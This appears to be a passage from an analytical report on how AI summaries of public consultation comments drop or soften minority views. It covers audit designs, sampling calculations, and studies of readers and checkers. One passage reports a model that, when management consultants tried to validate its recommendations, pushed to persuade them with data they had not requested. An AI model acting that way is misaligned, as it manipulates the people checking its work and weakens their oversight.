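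The auditor then saves the output of every layer, along with the prompt and the model version. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) does this with a chain of three agents, in which the first reports what a text contains, the second assesses the report and the third classifies it. These records let the auditor find the layer where a point disappeared or a demand became a suggestion.

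To measure how much each layer contributes to the loss, the auditor replaces or removes one layer at a time. For example, people could write the summary while the AI does everything else, or a model could write the briefing directly from the table of labels. The briefing has to stay the same length in every version, because otherwise removing a layer might seem to help only because the briefing got longer. Bu and colleagues tested their chains one stage at a time after a rule for predicting which stage would cause the damage failed on new chains.

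Changing one layer at a time can still mislead the auditor. If the summary and the briefing would both drop the shopkeeper's condition, repairing only the summary doesn't change what the official reads, so the summary looks harmless. The auditor should therefore also compare each layer's output with its input. Three layers that can each be human or AI give only eight combinations, so a well-funded audit could test them all.

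Real comments seldom include enough examples of a rare view to measure how often it survives, so the auditor adds invented ones to a copy of the consultation, which leaves the real one undistorted. For example, the auditor might add a demand to move the school crossing to one, five or 50 of 5,000 comments, and word it politely in some and angrily in others. If the demand disappears at five mentions but survives at 50, it was lost because it was rare. If only the angry versions survive, the polite ones were lost because of their wording.

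Some copies should contain no planted demand. If the briefing mentions the crossing in 30% of runs with the demand and 10% of runs without it, a third of the apparent successes could be guesses.

The audit also needs a human chain for comparison, because people lose a great deal too when they pass information on. Bartlett found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and that people were often satisfied with how well they had passed a story on. The human teams should get the same comments, instructions and length limits as the AI. Using several teams shows how much the results vary between them.

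Finally, the auditor reports the losses separately for each group and each kind of view. The table shows invented results for a chain in which common points make up 95% of everything people said. Each figure is the share of points that survive.

| Points | After labelling | After the summary | In the AI briefing | In a briefing from a human chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 98% | 95% | 90% | 92% |
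| Rare | 80% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| All | 97% | 92% | 86% | 89% |

Rare points are two and a half times as likely to survive in the human chain as in the AI chain, although the AI chain looks nearly as good in the bottom row. In the AI chain, labelling keeps 80% of rare points, the summary keeps half of those, and the briefing keeps only a quarter of what it receives, so the council should fix the briefing first.

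Li and colleagues found that none of the 49 studies they reviewed had measured how errors build up through a chain of judges. For medical systems, they recommend also looking for cases where every judge fails at once, such as rare diseases. In a consultation, such cases might include comments in dialect or objections that fit none of the themes. People need to score these cases themselves, because a judge that overlooks the same things as the summariser will score the summary as complete.

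## What human checks on the intermediary catch and miss

A full audit takes time and money, so most AI summaries will never get one. In everyday use, catching an error depends on the decision-maker who reads the output, a specialist who checks a sample, or the person whose views the output conveys. Each of them has different material to compare the output with.

| What went wrong | Decision-maker with only the output | Specialist with the output and its source | Person represented |
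|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Can't see it | Can see it after reading the source | Can see it if the missing point was theirs |
| Changed weight between views | Can't see it | Can see it by counting across many comments | Can't see it without other people's comments |
| Softened wording | Can't see it | Can see it | Best placed to see it |
| Invented content | Can see it only if it is implausible | Can see it | Can see it if it concerns them |
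| A requirement turned into a suggestion | Can't see it | Can see it by asking what the source makes binding | Best placed to see it |

People also miss errors they could have seen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. In aviation and monitoring work, this bias has led people to follow wrong advice and overlook problems the system failed to flag.

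### How far a summary moves its reader

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had people decide whether to buy products after reading either a customer's review or an LLM's summary of it. The 70 participants saw products such as headsets and radios, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* They chose to buy in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. Alessa and colleagues add in their replies to peer reviewers that people would pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading the summary.

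The published abstract describes this result as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase 62% more likely (84 ÷ 52 = 1.62). The researchers used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, so the experiment measures the effect of that error, not the average effect of AI summaries on shoppers.

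An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), found that four models made this error in only about 4% of summaries of product reviews. They more often made a positive review sound neutral. If each summary with the error raised the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points, the average rise across all summaries would be about 1.3 points, and the summaries that made positive reviews sound neutral would lower that average.

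The final version reports that summaries changed the tone of their source in 26% of cases, but some of those changes may be false alarms. GPT-4o-mini classified each review and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and its labels matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes on a review and its summary were unrelated, its labels could differ in up to 15% of pairs with the same tone (1 − 0.92² = 0.154). Three of the first four models had measured rates of tone change close to that upper limit, at 14.5% to 16% on product reviews. The mistakes are probably related, since an ambiguous review tends to have an ambiguous summary, so the false alarm rate should be lower. The study also didn't test summaries written by people, as one peer reviewer pointed out.

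Other experiments found smaller effects. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics. Some results included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take a person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle slightly increased the effect on attitudes, but had no clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

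Those summaries were one-sided by design. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which people read about history in either Wikipedia's text or a chatbot's default summary. On a scale where higher scores are more liberal, their opinions averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the chatbot.

The most relevant experiment for public consultations is probably the one in *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026), in which 144 people read simulated online discussions with different kinds of AI summary. Prose summaries made polarised discussions seem balanced. Percentages of agreement and disagreement made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. An official who wants to know how many people oppose a bus lane needs the percentages, but may then give too little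 weight to a good argument from the minority.

### Whether readers notice, and whether the original corrects them

In *First Impressions* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested what happens when people see both a summary and its sources. They asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying four products for a friend. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description. They then read an AI summary and a set of four customer reviews, in random order, and rated the product again after each. The researchers edited real Amazon summaries to create a positive and a negative version that covered the same features.

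The table shows how far a summary moved people's attitudes in the summary's direction. The figures come from the study's statistical model, for someone with an average earlier rating.

| When people read the summary | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| After the reviews | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |

Positive summaries may have had less effect because the seller's description had already made people fairly favourable. The reviews, by contrast, influenced people about equally whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people's opinions shifted more towards the reviews.

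A reader misled by a summary can therefore still recover by reading the original afterwards, but many won't read it. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on the links below it.

Participants also seemed to underrate the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. This fits with Project Deal, where people barely noticed that a weaker agent had got them worse prices. But comparing the two percentages is an imperfect test, because whichever text came first had more chance to change a rating, and the second often repeated it. People can also reasonably find reviews more helpful for reasons unrelated to how far their rating moved. Real summaries are also usually less one-sided than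 the edited ones.

A cleaner test records what people think before they see the AI's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, does this for estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. It measures anchoring as:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI's| + |final − own|)

Suppose an official reads 100 comments and estimates that 80% oppose the lane. A summary then implies 50%, and the official revises the estimate to 65%. The official's reliance on the summary is 15 / (15 + 15) = 0.5, where 0 means ignoring the summary and 1 means adopting its figure. Moving towards the AI helps when the AI is right, so the study separately counts cases in which someone was right alone and wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. A council could use the same method to test whether its officials correct a bad summary or accept its errors.

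### Errors that checkers miss with the source in front of them

A specialist who checks an AI's work can compare it with the source, but that isn't always enough. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten statements about companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each on the same screen as the table from the company's report. The workers thought an AI had produced the statements, but the researchers had written them and planted errors in some.

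| Planted error | Workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82% |
| Correct number for the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that the task's rules excluded | 31% |

The workers were good at comparing a number with a table but much worse at understanding which numbers mattered. Catching an omission is closer to the harder task, because a checker has to recognise that the shopkeeper's condition matters before failing a summary for leaving it out.

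Half of the workers had to enter the correct number whenever they rejected a statement. They rejected fewer statements, whether right or wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Workers with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made unaided. Specialists might also do better than online workers. Even so, an organisation that wants staff to report bad summaries should probably make reporting quick and include some people who are sceptical of AI among its checkers.

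Asking the model to defend its own summary is a poor substitute for reading the source. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes management consultants who tried to validate a model's business recommendations. The model responded by trying to persuade them, including with large amounts of data they had not requested.

### What a sample of 60 can establish

Suppose 5% of a council's summaries are defective and a specialist checks 60 at random. The sample will contain three defective summaries on average, and it has about a 95% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

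This calculation assumes that the specialist recognises every defect. If the specialist recognises only 31%, the rate for the hardest errors in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the chance of finding at least one falls to:

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.31)⁶⁰ = 61%

Getting back to 95% would take 192 summaries. A specialist who reads only the summaries would find almost no omissions, however many they checked.

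Finding no defects is also weaker evidence when the checker misses some. If a perfect checker finds none in 60 checks, a defect rate above 5% is unlikely, but if the checker recognises 31% of defects, the same result makes only rates above about 16% unlikely.

The order of reading also matters. A specialist who reads the summary first may then search the source only for evidence that supports it. The specialist could instead read the source, write down what a decision-maker must know, and then open the summary. This is slow. Asylum caseworkers without the AI tool took 72 minutes to review a transcript, and at that rate one person would need 72 hours, or about two working weeks, to review 60. For consultation comments of a few sentences, it might take an afternoon.

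Random sampling can miss a fault that affects a small group. If a tool garbles every comment written in dialect, and these make up 1% of the total, a random sample of 60 comments has only a 45% chance of including one. A council can take an extra sample from the affected group, but only if it has thought to check that group.

Specialists are also the only checkers who can see drift. One softened objection might be an accident, but 12 softened objections and no sharpened ones would be hard to explain by chance. As with the Home Office's checks, though, specialists may disagree about what counts as a defect, and sampling doesn't correct the summaries they don't check.

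### The Habermas Machine

The person represented knows what they meant, which neither an official nor a specialist can look up. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built this knowledge into a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It helps a group write a shared statement in five steps:

1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question.
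2. An LLM drafts several possible group statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks one draft.
5. Participants criticise that draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write and choose a revised statement.

Suppose five residents discuss the bus lane and the LLM drafts three statements. Draft A supports the lane, draft B supports it once the council has moved the school crossing, and draft C opposes it. Two residents prefer A, then B, then C. Two prefer C, then B, then A. A parent prefers B, then C, then A. B beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, so a voting rule that picks the winner of every head-to-head contest would choose B, although only the parent ranked it first.

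Suppose the second model wrongly predicts that the parent would rank C above B. Draft C then beats each of the other drafts by three to two, so this one error reverses the result and the group sees a statement against the lane. The parent can still object in the last step, which is why the criticism matters more for fidelity than the prediction does.

In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them more informative, clearer and less biased. Participants often changed their views afterwards and moved closer together. The researchers compared the texts' embeddings and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

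That is encouraging for minorities, but people can approve a statement that doesn't faithfully convey their views. Tessler and colleagues designed the system to maximise the group's approval, and vague wording is one way to get everyone to approve. The parent might accept "the council should consider the safety of children", even though it no longer makes the lane depend on the crossing. Embeddings might not reveal the difference, because both versions are about the same topic. An official who receives the agreed statement doesn't learn who still disagreed unless the organisers attach the remaining criticisms.

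Some philosophers object to such systems even if they work well. Lazar and Manuali point out that summarising, taken to its limit, is a way of deciding, because it turns many views into one. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, not just for their results, so machines shouldn't take them over. They also want fair and transparent procedures to settle matters where people have unequal power and deep disagreements. They would keep LLMs out of formal decisions but let them support informal public debate. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that deliberation depends on.

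These objections are strong when a machine replaces a meeting where people would have listened to one another. They are weaker against a summary of written comments, since the respondents would never have met. A predicted ranking is still a poor substitute for a vote when participants can vote themselves.

Using AI may also discourage some people from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if it used AI, an "AI penalty". If those who stay away hold different opinions from those who take part, even a perfect statement of the group's view would misrepresent the public.

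The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that researchers have done relatively little to test LLMs in deliberation. Lazar and Manuali describe one useful check by Fish and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to write a short list of statements on abortion policy and assigned one to each participant. Of the participants, 84% said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Most summarising tools don't include this check, which also identifies the other 16%, so that an organiser could ask them what was missing.

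### Links, corrections and direct access

Linking each claim in a summary to its source passage makes invented content and changed wording easier to find, though following the links takes time. Wang and colleagues recommend such links for product reviews and note that Google's AI summaries already have them, but they didn't test whether links improve decisions. Workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues didn't need links because the source was already on the screen, yet they still missed most of the errors that required judgement.

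Since links can't reveal omissions, software could also list the comments that the summary doesn't cite. If the shopkeeper's condition were on that list, an official would have a chance of finding it. But the list might be very long, and it would leave out a comment if the summary cited any other part of it. None of these studies tested such a list.

A right to see and correct the summary of one's own view helps catch omissions and softening that only the person would recognise. The evidence for this is indirect, because participants in the Habermas Machine experiments corrected a group's statement rather than a record of their own view. The check needn't take much work in a consultation. The council could email the shopkeeper that it had counted her comment under "loading and parking", and she could reply that it had missed the crossing. If 1,000 people checked their labels, 160 objected,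 and each objection took ten minutes to review, the reviews would take about 27 hours.

Many people won't check, just as few Habermolt users corrected their agents. Those who do may have more time or confidence, so corrections could make the results less representative. Someone might also use a correction to strengthen their original claim, and a company might use one to suppress criticism. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking challenges to review summaries against the original reviews. For an asylum claim, the caseworker would need to see both the transcript and the correction, because new information may be important even if the summary was accurate. People also can't tell from their own entry whether the final report gives the right weight to everyone else's.

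Giving decision-makers the original comments has the best experimental support, provided they read some. Suppose 80% of 5,000 comments oppose the lane and the briefing describes residents as "divided". An official who reads 20 random comments has about a 91% chance of finding at least 14 opposed, which would cast doubt on the briefing's overall tone. Judging by the results of Wang and colleagues, reading the comments before the summary should also reduce the summary's influence. But if only five people mention the crossing, the official has a 2% chance of seeing any of their comments, so rare points need a separate list or a correction from the people who made them.

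### When nobody would read the comments anyway

Enríquez and colleagues note that government agencies struggle to learn anything from huge numbers of comments, many of them duplicates. Noveck, writing for Reboot Democracy, describes governments that collect more contributions than they can process, so residents' ideas disappear without a response. When a reviewer asked Alessa and colleagues for a comparison with human summaries, they replied that hiring people to write summaries isn't feasible at the scale at which companies use LLMs.

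The case for using an AI summary is good when a consultation receives 100,000 responses. An official with time to read 60 of them would have only a 6% chance of seeing a point that 100 people made. An AI summary that kept such points a quarter of the time would do better, despite its faults. If a person had to read every response, officials could end up reading none of them, or the government could stop holding consultations.

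But the reply is a reason to use a summary, not to leave it unchecked. At a minute per comment, one person would need almost a year of full-time work to read 100,000 comments. Checking 60 of them against the tool's output would take an hour or two.

The reply is much weaker when somebody would otherwise have read the original, such as a caseworker who has to read an asylum interview or a reviewer who has to read a paper. In those cases, an AI summary has to do better than the person's own reading or add something to it.
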